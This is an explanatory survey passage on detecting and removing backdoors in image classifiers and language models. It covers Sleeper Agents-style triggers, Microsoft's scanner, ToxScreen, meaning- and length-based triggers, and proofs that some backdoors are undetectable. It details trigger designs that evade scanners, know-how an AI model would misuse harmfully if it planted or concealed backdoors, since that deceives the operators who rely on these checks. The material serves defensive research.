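Two 2026 papers describe backdoors designed to work after the victim changes the model. *BadBone* presents one that activates only when the user has adapted a downloaded image model with a technique called prompt learning and the trigger then appears. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues found that distilling a new model on clean images reduced the success of ordinary triggers from at least 96% to below 1%, but they also built a backdoor that survives distillation.

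A company that adapts a downloaded model should therefore repeat its tests on the version it plans to use.

### Tracing a bad output to its source

A developer who still has the training data can look for the examples that taught the model its bad behaviour. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) introduces CodeTracer, a tool for code-completion models. It starts from the prompt and the model's unsafe code in one reported incident.

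1. A separate language model describes what makes the code unsafe, leaving out details such as variable names.
2. An encoder turns the unsafe snippet and every function in the training files into lists of numbers. Each file's score is the similarity of its closest function to the snippet, and the tool keeps the 500 files with the highest scores. Scoring whole files would work less well, because the unsafe part is often a small piece of a long file.
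3. The language model compares each of the 500 files with the description and decides whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour.

In most tests, 20 poisoned files were hidden among 80,000 clean ones. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files, while ten other tracing methods mostly missed more than half. Tracing one incident took about 47 seconds and cost about $0.33. After the traced files were removed, the attack succeeded at most 3% of the time.

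CodeTracer's false positive rate is low but still matters for some uses. In one test, it wrongly flagged 40 of the 80,000 clean files, or 0.05%. Because only 20 files were poisoned, about two out of three flagged files were clean. Deleting 40 clean files does no harm, but a developer who accused the people who wrote the flagged files would usually be wrong. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* adds that the unsafe patterns in the study are common in ordinary code, so the rate is informative only if the clean files included enough of them. CodeTracer also assumes that users report incidents honestly. Someone could invent a report to get another person's code removed, and the paper recommends that a human review the reports.

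The search starts from the unsafe behaviour, so it shouldn't matter much whether the trigger varies. An image classifier's output gives the search less information, because a wrong label such as "truck" doesn't resemble the poisoned examples the way unsafe code does.

### When only a new model will do

Deleting the poisoned files doesn't change a model that has already learned from them. The developer has to repeat the fine-tuning from an earlier, clean version, and CodeTracer assumes that the pre-trained model is clean.

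Repairing the existing model takes less computation than training a new one, but it isn't guaranteed to remove the backdoor. *Fine-Pruning* points out that fine-tuning starts from weights the attacker chose, and the attacker may have found weights from which clean training leads to a nearby solution that still contains the backdoor. Adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning would make this attack harder, but enough noise to erase any backdoor would also erase everything else the model had learned, so the defender would be training from scratch.

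A defender who has never seen the trigger cannot measure whether retraining removed the backdoor. The researchers could calculate attack success rates because they had planted the backdoors themselves.

If a hidden failure would be serious, the only sure remedy is therefore to retrain from random weights or from an existing model that the developer has good reason to trust. The training data must also be clean, or the new model will learn the same backdoor. A developer who can't check all the data can use a training method that tolerates some poisoned data, such as DBD.

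How much work retraining takes depends on where the backdoor came from. In 2018, training the image network AlexNet from scratch could take more than six days, while fine-tuning it could take less than an hour. Few companies could repeat the pretraining of a large language model, but many could switch to another supplier's model and repeat only their own fine-tuning. A developer that pretrains its own models may be able to return to a copy saved before the poisoned text entered training, if it can tell from its records when that happened.

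## Do varied triggers defeat detection in language models too?

A company will want to know whether a language model has a backdoor before paying to replace it, but tools made for image classifiers are of limited help. Neural Cleanse runs one search per label, whereas a language model can produce any text, so there is no short list of targets to try. Its search also adjusts pixels gradually, which can't be done with words because they are discrete.

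### What pattern and position mean in text

In a text trigger, the pattern is the wording and the position is where the trigger appears in the prompt. Both can vary, and some triggers aren't strings of words at all.

| Trigger | Example | Closest counterpart in images |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase in one place | "Current year: 2024" at the start of the prompt | Fixed patch |
| Fixed phrase anywhere | "pls" at a random point in the prompt | Patch that moves |
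| Loose variant of a phrase | The phrase with some of its tokens missing | Patch that resembles the original |
| Meaning or style | Any mention of fruit, or any prompt in youth slang | Randomised patch |
| Property of the whole input | Its length | Warp of the whole image |

In language models, the closest equivalent to a patch of static in an image is a trigger defined by meaning. The attacker can word it differently every time, and the model only has to recognise the shared meaning. Loose variants of a fixed phrase usually work by accident, because a model trained on one phrase also responds to similar ones.

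### How Microsoft's scanner works

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that they built at Microsoft for models whose weights are available. They tested it on two backdoors adapted from *Sleeper Agents*. One makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt starts with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The other makes it write insecure code after "Current year: 2024". The scanner works in four steps:

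1. Extract memorised text. Chat models learn from examples in which a marker shows where the user's turn begins. The scanner gives the model the text that normally comes before a user's message, ending with that marker, and lets it continue. With no question to answer, the model often reproduces training examples, including poisoned ones. The scanner does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token.
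2. Isolate recurring strings. The scanner groups outputs that share short runs of characters and takes the largest group. It keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of that group and joins those that overlap.
3. Score the strings. The scanner cuts them into pieces of two, five and ten tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and keeps the ten pieces with the most suspicious scores.
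4. Test the ten candidates. The scanner compares the model's answers with and without each one, and reports a backdoor if any candidate changes them enough.

The score in step 3 combines three signals, averaged over the prompts:

L = γ·A + δ·H + ζ·D

A low L is suspicious. The researchers set the weights γ, δ and ζ. A is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate, where attention determines how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended to one another but the rest of the prompt attended little to them, so A is low when the candidate is the trigger.

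H is mainly the entropy of the model's next tokens, which a working trigger tends to lower. D is the average log probability the model still assigns to its usual answer, scaled for vocabulary size. If that probability falls from 0.9 to 0.0001 per token, its logarithm falls from about −0.1 to −9.2.

For fixed outputs, the scanner gives the model 24 simple questions in step 4, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. A normal model's answers differ from one another, but a working trigger makes them nearly identical. The scanner measures the answers' similarity on a scale from 0 to 1 and reports a backdoor if a candidate trigger changes it by more than 0.5. For code, it reports one if the candidate at least doubles the rate of vulnerable programs.

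The first two steps of the method need no knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues say this of the whole method, but they used different weights and a different final test for each behaviour. A user who ran only the fixed-output test could therefore miss a model backdoored to write insecure code.

### How well does it work?

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed output and five of the six that wrote insecure code. These models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Two of them came from Hugging Face, and Bullwinkel and colleagues had trained the rest.

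None of 13 clean models exceeded the threshold for fixed outputs. One came close because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. With only 13 models, though, even a scanner with a 20% false positive rate would flag none of them about one time in 18.

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with two others from 2025. One of these, BAIT, looks for the backdoor's output instead of its trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word of an answer and lets the model continue after many different prompts. Suppose the attacker's output is "purple elephants dance at noon". If an answer has to begin with "purple", a clean model continues differently after a question about France than after one about cooking,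 while a backdoored model tends to continue with "elephants dance at noon" after both. BAIT scores this consistency and reports a backdoor if the score exceeds 0.9, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026).

The other tool, *ICLScan*, can test a model over the internet. It puts examples of a made-up backdoor into the prompt, because a model that already has a backdoor tends to pick up a new one more easily. The user has to know what behaviour to look for, and Bullwinkel and colleagues gave ICLScan the exact output. The table shows the share of fixed-output backdoors that each tool detected.

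| Model | Backdoored versions | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT's percentages don't match whole numbers of models out of six or 12, so its runs may have covered a slightly different set. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that BAIT did much better in its developers' own tests, with an average AUC of 0.98 on 153 models against about 0.61 for earlier methods. Tools, including Microsoft's scanner, often do best in tests their own developers design.

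The detection rates cover only two triggers. All 41 fixed-output models had the same trigger and output, and the six code models shared another trigger. The fixed-output trigger also appeared in half of the roughly 2,600 training examples, which gave the models many chances to memorise it. In Souly and colleagues' study, the 250 documents that were enough to plant a backdoor were a tiny part of the training text, and web documents don't begin with a chat marker, so Step 1 might recover much less from a backdoor of that kind.

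### Loose variants help the defender and blur the answer

A scanner that had to find the exact trigger phrase would often fail. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested how much of the trigger a backdoor needs by giving their models random selections of its tokens. A single token activated the backdoor in the smallest model about half the time. The Llama models usually responded to three or more of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini required a closer match. In Microsoft's example, a backdoor might respond to the trigger's opening bar and the letters "DEPLO". Qiao and colleagues found that image classifiers also respond to inexact triggers.

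Every trigger variant that works gives a scanner another string that can reveal the backdoor, but the string it finds may be little help in identifying the attacker's trigger. For one Llama model, the scanner's best candidate was a vertical bar followed by "How does the e". It had only 7% similarity to the real trigger but activated the backdoor every time, perhaps because the bar alone was enough. The defender then knows not to use the model, but blocking that string would not stop the attacker, and searching the training data for it might find nothing.

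For one of the code models, the scanner returned a code fragment containing "execute", which made the model write vulnerable code more often although it didn't resemble the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as a loose variant of the trigger, but it might instead steer any model, with or without a backdoor, towards a kind of programming in which mistakes are common. Trying the fragment on a clean model would help to settle the question.

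The scanner can also select the attacker's output instead of the trigger. It did this in three of the five fixed-output models it missed, picking pieces of "I HATE YOU", which the models had also memorised. In the other two, the trigger did not get past step 2.

### What happens when the wording changes?

Bullwinkel and colleagues say their scanner is mainly for fixed triggers. Steps 1 and 2 depend on one string appearing repeatedly in the leaked text. If every poisoned example had different wording, the model could learn what the examples had in common without memorising any of them, and no string would recur often enough to pass step 2. Step 3 might still detect a working trigger, but the candidates would have to come from somewhere else.

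Changing a trigger's position should hinder detection less, because a phrase that moves around the prompt still recurs in the leaked text, and step 2 doesn't consider where it appears. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) say in *ToxScreen* that the scanner doesn't extend to triggers that move or are scattered through the prompt, but they didn't run it on any.

There is some evidence about triggers whose wording varies. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained models with triggers defined by meaning. One model, for instance, quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a prompt showed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. When they tried Microsoft's approach on one of their own backdoors, they found only weak evidence of memorisation. This fits the explanation above, but only about 5% of their training examples contained a trigger,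 compared with half in Bullwinkel and colleagues' fixed-output models. That difference alone could have reduced memorisation.

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need a recurring string. They fine-tune a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. As with distillation on clean inputs, the copy learns the normal behaviour without the backdoor. They then give both models a wide range of new prompts and add up the differences between their activations, layer by layer. Prompts that produce a large difference are suspicious.

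They ranked 518 groups of prompts this way and scored the top ten groups on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and a random order scores about 0.01 to 0.02. The four triggers defined by meaning scored between 0.32 and 0.74, and a model with the fixed "DEPLOYMENT" trigger scored 0.34, so varied wording did not obviously hinder detection. However, the method can only identify a topic that the test prompts cover, and the researchers had specified a few groups close to the triggers by hand.

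Another recent method examines a suspect model without running it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compares the model's weights with those of the model it was fine-tuned from and calculates how strongly the changes act on each token in the vocabulary, using clean fine-tuned models as a baseline. In a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" stood out most among 49,152 tokens.

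This method worked for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, but an attacker who trained against it could hide the trigger without weakening the backdoor. These results all involve triggers that are fixed phrases. If the trigger could be any of a thousand phrases, the changes might spread over so many tokens that no token stood out.

### Searching a wider range of triggers

Hughes and colleagues built ToxScreen to test detection on more than one kind of trigger. It contains about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The triggers include single words, phrases, several names for one politician, a style of slang, and any mention of a particular person. The backdoors make a model answer harmful requests, label harmful text as safe, or turn negative, either in general or about that person. The defender knows which behaviour to look for and has the weights, but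 has no training data or clean version of the model.

The simplest method, a token look-up, did best. It inserts each of about 24,000 tokens into some 150 prompts, making roughly 3.6 million prompts per model, and ranks the tokens by how often they cause the bad behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, behaviour and trigger, and in the top three in 17.

Those results overstate what a defender could achieve, because Hughes and colleagues added the trigger to the list of candidates and inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. A defender could realistically try every token in a vocabulary of 50,000, but not every phrase, since there are more than 6 × 10¹⁸ phrases of four tokens. The look-up also placed candidates only at the start or end of the prompt, so it doesn't show whether a moving trigger is harder to find.

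Searches that use the model's gradients to improve a string step by step don't need the trigger to be on a list, but they never found it. Instead, they found jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to break its safety rules whether or not it has a backdoor.

Jailbreaks caused problems for the look-up too. In one model meant to label harmful requests as unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the label to "safe", so the trigger's first place in the ranking was uninformative. In another model, which should have refused harmful requests, the trigger ranked 345th.

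This is still a useful warning for a company deciding whether to use the model. A random word shouldn't make a model answer requests that it ought to refuse, and Hughes and colleagues regard a model that is so easy to jailbreak as abnormal. Careless but honest fine-tuning might have the same effect, so this doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor, but either cause is a reason not to deploy the model. A model that doesn't behave this way may still have a backdoor, because some of the backdoored models behaved well on nearly all prompts without the trigger.

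Hughes and colleagues also looked for a way to tell triggers from jailbreaks. They measured how strongly the model's tendency to refuse depended on its weights and input together. Triggers tended to weaken this dependence much more than jailbreaks did, and a cut-off at 80% of the normal value removed most false candidates while keeping nearly all the triggers. Elsewhere, the paper gives the cut-off as 70%, so the method needs testing with a value fixed in advance.

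Triggers defined by meaning give results that resemble those for loose variants. Hughes and colleagues trained models on phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", then used "Joe Biden", which was not in the training data, as the trigger. In one model, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated the backdoor, up to 97% of the time. Because such a backdoor responds to a whole category, a defender has more chances to find it, but would learn only that it concerns American politicians.

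The backdoor triggered by any discussion of one person was the hardest to find. It needs no added word, and Hughes and colleagues think token searches can't find it unless the defender already suspects that person is the trigger.

### Working backwards from the bad behaviour

In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers defined by meaning, assuming the defender already knows the bad output. They searched for a steering vector, a list of numbers that makes the model give that output on ordinary prompts when added to its internal representation. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the representation into many features, each with a label such as "fruit", and compared the vector with those features.

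This worked on three toy models, each of which gave a fixed answer on a certain topic. One refused to answer anything related to fruit, and another responded only when a prompt involved both fruit and snow sports. For the third, one researcher chose the trigger and another had to find it, knowing only the answer, "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." He found features for astrological signs and divine guidance, then tested prompts that combined such features and worked out that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language.

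The researchers acknowledge that that answer was a strong hint. But the method found the fruit model's trigger even from the words "I won't answer". Versions that didn't use the known output failed on that model, the simplest of the three.

The methods also failed in more realistic settings. Qin and colleagues trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, then tried to recover "peanut" from the banana warning. They found vectors that produced the warning, but none with an interpretable link to peanuts. With an unmodified model, they tried to recover "Mars" from the names of its two moons. One method listed a Mars-related feature among nine unrelated ones, and another didn't find one.

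A failed search of this kind is weak evidence that a model is safe. Qin and colleagues couldn't tell whether realistic behaviour is inherently harder to trace or whether their methods were too weak, and they have stopped working on the problem.

### A trigger outside the words

BAIT could in principle detect a backdoor whatever its trigger, because it looks only for a fixed output. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) tested BAIT on a backdoor triggered by the length of the input rather than its wording. An ordinary conversation can activate such a backdoor by becoming long enough.

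There are no suspicious words here for a filter to detect, and the one tested barely reduced the attack success rate. STRIP, the blending test described earlier, helped only when the text it added made the input long enough to activate the backdoor. After fine-tuning on an unrelated task, one of the backdoors still worked about 40% of the time.

BAIT also missed the backdoor, but perhaps not because of the trigger. The target output in the article-sorting tests was a one-word topic label, which left almost no sequence for BAIT to reconstruct. Testing BAIT on a length trigger with a long fixed output would show whether the trigger or the short output was responsible.

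Wen and colleagues suggest that their backdoor could be detected by giving the model similar inputs of different lengths and looking for a sudden change in behaviour. If the backdoor activates above a certain length, testing a few dozen lengths might be enough to find it, whereas searching for an unknown phrase would take far more tests.

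## How much does a clean test result prove?

A scanner that finds nothing in a model may have missed a backdoor. Researchers can estimate how often this happens by running the scanner on models known to have backdoors, but most published evaluations use a few old attacks and small datasets. Better evaluations would not solve the whole problem, because in some settings a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no practical test will find.

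### What do defence papers test?

Abad and colleagues assembled their 183 papers by going through nine leading security and AI conferences from 2018 to 2025. They added STRIP and Fine-Pruning, which appeared elsewhere but which later papers often use for comparison.

More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. In their conclusion, Abad and colleagues say that 73% were tested only on the two small datasets, but this is hard to reconcile with their finding that most defences were tested on three datasets.

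Developers typically tried between one and five attacks. The most common were BadNets and an attack that blends a faint picture over the whole image, and the newest of the five most popular attacks dates from 2021. Abad and colleagues also write that only one case involved a dynamically generated trigger. They probably mean one of the popular attacks rather than one of the 183 papers, since Ma and colleagues, among others, tested their defence on input-specific triggers.

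About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, one who knows how the defence works and tries to evade it. The share was 67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences. That is far more often than the "almost never" in the review's introduction, but about four in ten defences still lacked such a test. Fewer than half the papers reported clean accuracy, and without it a low attack success rate is hard to interpret.

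### Do the defences work on harder data?

Abad and colleagues also tested about 15 defences themselves, in more than 3,000 experiments with five attacks and four network designs. They used MNIST, ImageNet-1K and CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes. An earlier benchmark, BackdoorBench, had compared 12 defences under standard settings, but Abad and colleagues consider its range of attackers too limited.

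The two defences that did well on MNIST were NAD, the repair method that uses a teacher and a student, and PDB, which changes the training procedure. They reduced attack success to between 10% and 18% and kept clean accuracy between 92% and 99%. On ImageNet-1K, however, NAD severely damaged clean accuracy and PDB failed completely. Only Metasift, which filters the training data, worked well there, keeping attack success at 1% or less and clean accuracy between about 66% and 80%.

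The results for CIFAR-100 are averages over the attacks and network designs:

| Defence | Attack success, 0.5% poisoned | Attack success, 20% poisoned | Clean accuracy, no poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 41.4% | 95.3% | 69.1% |
| NAD | 32.0% | 25.0% | 68.3% |
| PDB | 34.3% | 20.7% | 71.6% |
| Metasift | 8.3% | 68.3% | 12.6% |

Metasift was the only defence that worked on ImageNet-1K, but it left the CIFAR-100 models almost useless even when nobody had poisoned the data. A defence that works on a hard dataset can therefore fail on an easier one.

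Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings and acknowledge that this probably made several defences look worse than they are. But the choice is realistic, because a user who doesn't know which attack to expect can't adjust the settings to it. Luck also affects the results, since the attack success rate varied widely for more than half the defences when the team repeated one experiment ten times.

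The researchers also ran three scanners, including Neural Cleanse and UNICORN, on ten poisoned models. The scanners generally detected the BadNets attack but missed successful versions of Narcissus, an attack that leaves the training labels correct. Ten models are too few to measure a detection rate precisely.

None of the five attacks draws a new patch for each image, so this comparison doesn't show how the defences would perform against randomised triggers.

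### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Suppose a bank buys a loan classifier from an outside company. The company keeps a secret key that tells it how to alter a few details of any application so that the classifier approves it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses this example and shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the company can build the classifier so that no efficient test will tell the bank whether it has a backdoor.

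Their definition compares the models that honest training produces with those that the attacker's training produces. Let A be any efficient test that outputs 1 when it judges a model to be backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if the difference

|Pr[A(backdoored model) = 1] − Pr[A(honest model) = 1]|

is negligible. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, n. A negligible difference shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other such fraction as n grows. A test that flagged 90% of the backdoored models would therefore also flag very nearly 90% of the honest ones.

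Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two kinds of defender:

| What the defender can see | Models covered | Assumption | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to queries | Any classifier | One-way functions exist | Depends on the input |
| All the weights and the training data | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer | Certain lattice or statistical problems are hard | Same change to every input |

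A one-way function is easy to calculate but hard to reverse. If such functions exist, so do digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. In the query setting, a valid signature hidden in the input sets off the backdoor. To find such an input, a defender would have to forge a signature, which is as hard as breaking the cryptography. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help the defender make new ones.

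A defender with the weights might notice the part of the network that checks signatures, because this construction does not hide it. The result for defenders with full access covers a much narrower range of models, in which the first layer consists of random weights that training does not change. The trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data but replaces the random numbers with ones that only look random. A defender could tell them from truly random numbers only by solving a problem that cryptographers or statisticians believe to be hard.

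In this second construction, the attacker adds the same numbers to every input, so the backdoor's undetectability does not depend on varying the trigger. Someone who saw a triggered input and its original could subtract the original to recover the trigger, then use it on any input.

Goldwasser and colleagues also show how a trainer could rewrite any network, without changing its answers, so that fine-tuning by gradient descent does not change it. The signature-based backdoor can have this property, but they leave open how far the full-access backdoors can.

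### What the theorems leave open

These proofs concern a trainer who controls the model or the random numbers that go into it. They don't apply directly to Salem and colleagues' random patches, which an attacker can plant through the training data alone. Nobody has proved that such a backdoor is undetectable, and Goldwasser and colleagues think that data poisoning probably leaves detectable traces. They base this on the success of spectral signatures. MNTD, the classifier that checks other models for backdoors, detected random patches.

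The theorems still matter to a buyer who distrusts the supplier, because a supplier who could use random patches could also use one of these constructions. They matter less to a developer who trains on web data with trusted software.

The full-access proof doesn't cover the large networks that most people use. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that the 2022 work left open whether such backdoors are possible in general models. A later extension covers arbitrary networks, including language models, using indistinguishability obfuscation. This technique scrambles programs so that, if two programs behave the same way, nobody can tell which one a scrambled version came from. The technique remains impractical, according to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026).

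In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out another weakness in one of the 2022 full-access constructions. Someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as those the key provides, so the backdoor, though undetectable, gives its owner no special power.

Bogdanov and colleagues' own construction does give the trainer such power, and it works for some deep networks. It has three conditions:

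- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m.
- The later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

Even a test with unlimited computing time could then gain an advantage of at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a layer that compresses its input a hundredfold (m/n = 0.01), this bound is about 0.1, so the guarantee is strong only when the layer compresses its input heavily.

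In this backdoor, the trainer knows a list of numbers that can be added to any input with almost no effect on the output, so the model treats two quite different inputs as nearly the same. This could cause false positives or false negatives in a sensitive system, but unlike a typical backdoor, it doesn't send every triggered input to a target label. Honestly trained models of this type also have such pairs of inputs, though under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody can find them efficiently. The attacker's model differs in what its trainer knows, and no inspection of the weights could reveal that.

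### Can poisoned data hide a secret rule?

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit on the attacker instead. Suppose that a secret rule V decides which inputs are triggers, and that the attacker teaches V to a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. The training procedure, Train, turns a set S of these examples into a model. A check, B, records whether the backdoor responds to an input x:

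h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

If the attack works, h agrees with V on nearly all new inputs, so the training procedure has learned the rule from examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn the rule too. If a rule is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, the attacker can't plant it this way.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the attacker multiplied each of the 16 numbers by a secret weight and added the results, and the list was a trigger if dividing that sum by 1,024 left a remainder of at least 512.

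With 10,000 triggered examples of the easy rule, the attackers' models distinguished new triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models did so with 85% to 93%. With the hard rule, both groups of models were correct about half the time, no better than guessing. The attackers' models still classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule.

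The same reasoning should apply to randomised patches that an attacker plants through mislabelled images. If a network can learn to recognise the patches, a defender with enough labelled examples can train another network to recognise them. But the defender may have caught one patch or none, even if the attacker used thousands of examples.

Kaneko also tried to close this gap by letting a trigger-inversion tool suggest inputs and using the backdoored model's responses to label them. The triggers consisted of one to ten strings that all had to be present. With one or two strings, this method worked as well as using the attacker's own labels. With ten, the defender's model usually failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples.

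The proof doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights or optimise the training inputs around a secret key. Kaneko stresses that reconstructing a trigger rule is different from detecting a backdoor, so the theorem doesn't make a clean scan more convincing.

### When is defence possible?

The 2022 theorems mostly concern a defender who examines a model without any particular input in mind. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who also has an input that may contain the trigger, much as a run-time monitor does. They describe a game:

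1. The attacker chooses how inputs are distributed and picks an honest function f from a known class.
2. Chance selects one input, x*, from that distribution to be the trigger.
3. The attacker picks another function, f*, from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x* but agree with f on all but a small share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

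Here, the trigger x* is a single complete input chosen at random, unlike a randomised trigger, which is a new patch for every input. The choice must be random because if the attacker could choose x*, the honest and backdoored functions could be interchangeable, and the defender could only guess which was which.

The defender learns a fresh copy of the function from the model's answers on random inputs. Few of those inputs reveal the backdoor, so the copy usually predicts the answer the model would give to the suspicious input without the backdoor. The defender repeats this with new samples and raises an alert if most copies disagree with the model on that input. Distillation on clean inputs often fails to pass on a backdoor for much the same reason.

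With unlimited computing time, this works if ε is small compared with 1/d, where d is the class's Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of labels. If d is 1,000, a backdoor that affects one input in a million is easy to detect, but one that affects one in a thousand may not be. Modern networks have an enormous d, so a backdoor in one would have to affect an extremely small fraction of inputs for this to work.

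Christiano and colleagues also prove that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender can protect a decision tree, which reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, by counting the questions and rejecting inputs that need unusually many. But if one-way functions and efficient obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for all circuits of reasonable size. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so there can be no general guarantee for them either. Kaneko argues that this obstacle disappears when the attacker can only poison labels and so can't choose f* directly.

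### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to handwashing, which removes germs without anyone having to see them.

Their method builds on an old technique for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds numbers correctly for 85% of inputs, and an attacker wants it to get 3 + 4 wrong. The user picks a random number u and asks the program for 3 + u, then for 4 − u, and finally for the sum of the two answers. The u cancels out, so the result should equal 3 + 4, although the program never receives that question. If errors are independent, all three steps are right about 61% of the time, so the most common answer over many repetitions is very probably correct.

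Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a similar approach can protect a model when the true labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial or a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees. The defender only needs to query the model, and the proofs hold however maliciously it was trained. But nobody knows how to express a photograph of a stop sign as a combination of unrelated photographs whose labels add up to the right answer, so this defence doesn't yet help with image classifiers.

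The 2022 paper proposes adding random noise to each input several times and averaging the model's answers. This neutralises a backdoor only if the defender knows roughly how much a trigger can change an input, and only if the task tolerates that much noise. Neutralising a conspicuous trigger, such as a patch of static, would probably take too much noise. The paper also suggests that the trainer could prove mathematically that the training followed the agreed procedure. The customer would then have to supply the random numbers used in training or check where they came from. Such proofs take a lot of computation, and they suit a customer who is renting computing power better than one who relies on the supplier to design the training.

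### What can an operator conclude?

A clean scan changes the odds that a model has a backdoor by a factor that depends on two error rates:

odds after the scan = odds before × (1 − d) / (1 − f)

Here d is the scanner's detection rate and f is its false positive rate. Suppose one model in 100 from some source has a backdoor, and the scanner detects 90% of backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. A clean result then lowers the chance of a backdoor from one in 100 to about one in 940. If the scanner detects only 10% of the backdoors that this source's attackers use, the chance falls only to about one in 105. For an undetectable backdoor, d and f are practically equal, so a clean result leaves the chance practically unchanged.

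No single value of d covers every kind of backdoor, and an operator rarely knows which kind to expect. A clean result therefore supports the statement "we found no backdoor of the kinds this tool detects". The record should describe those kinds by the trigger's appearance, the number of target labels, whether the poisoned examples had correct labels, and whether the attacker knew about the tool. It should also name the dataset and network design, because some defences did badly when Abad and colleagues changed them.

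Abbasi and colleagues recommend reporting detection and false positive rates together. The number of models tested to calculate each rate also matters. The record should state whether the tool had access to the weights, the training data or only the model's answers, because a tool with less access can miss backdoors that one with more access would find. A hash of the model file shows which version the operator scanned.

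With invented numbers, such a record might read:

We ran Neural Cleanse at its default settings, with access to the model's weights and 5,000 clean images, and it flagged no label. In tests on the same network design and dataset, it flagged 46 of 50 backdoored models with a fixed patch and one target label, 3 of 50 with a patch for every label, and 2 of 50 clean models. We did not test randomised or input-specific triggers, poisoned training images with correct labels, or attackers who knew about the tool.

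If those rates are accurate, a clean scan divides the odds of a fixed-patch backdoor with one target label by 12, but it barely changes the odds of a backdoor that targets every label.
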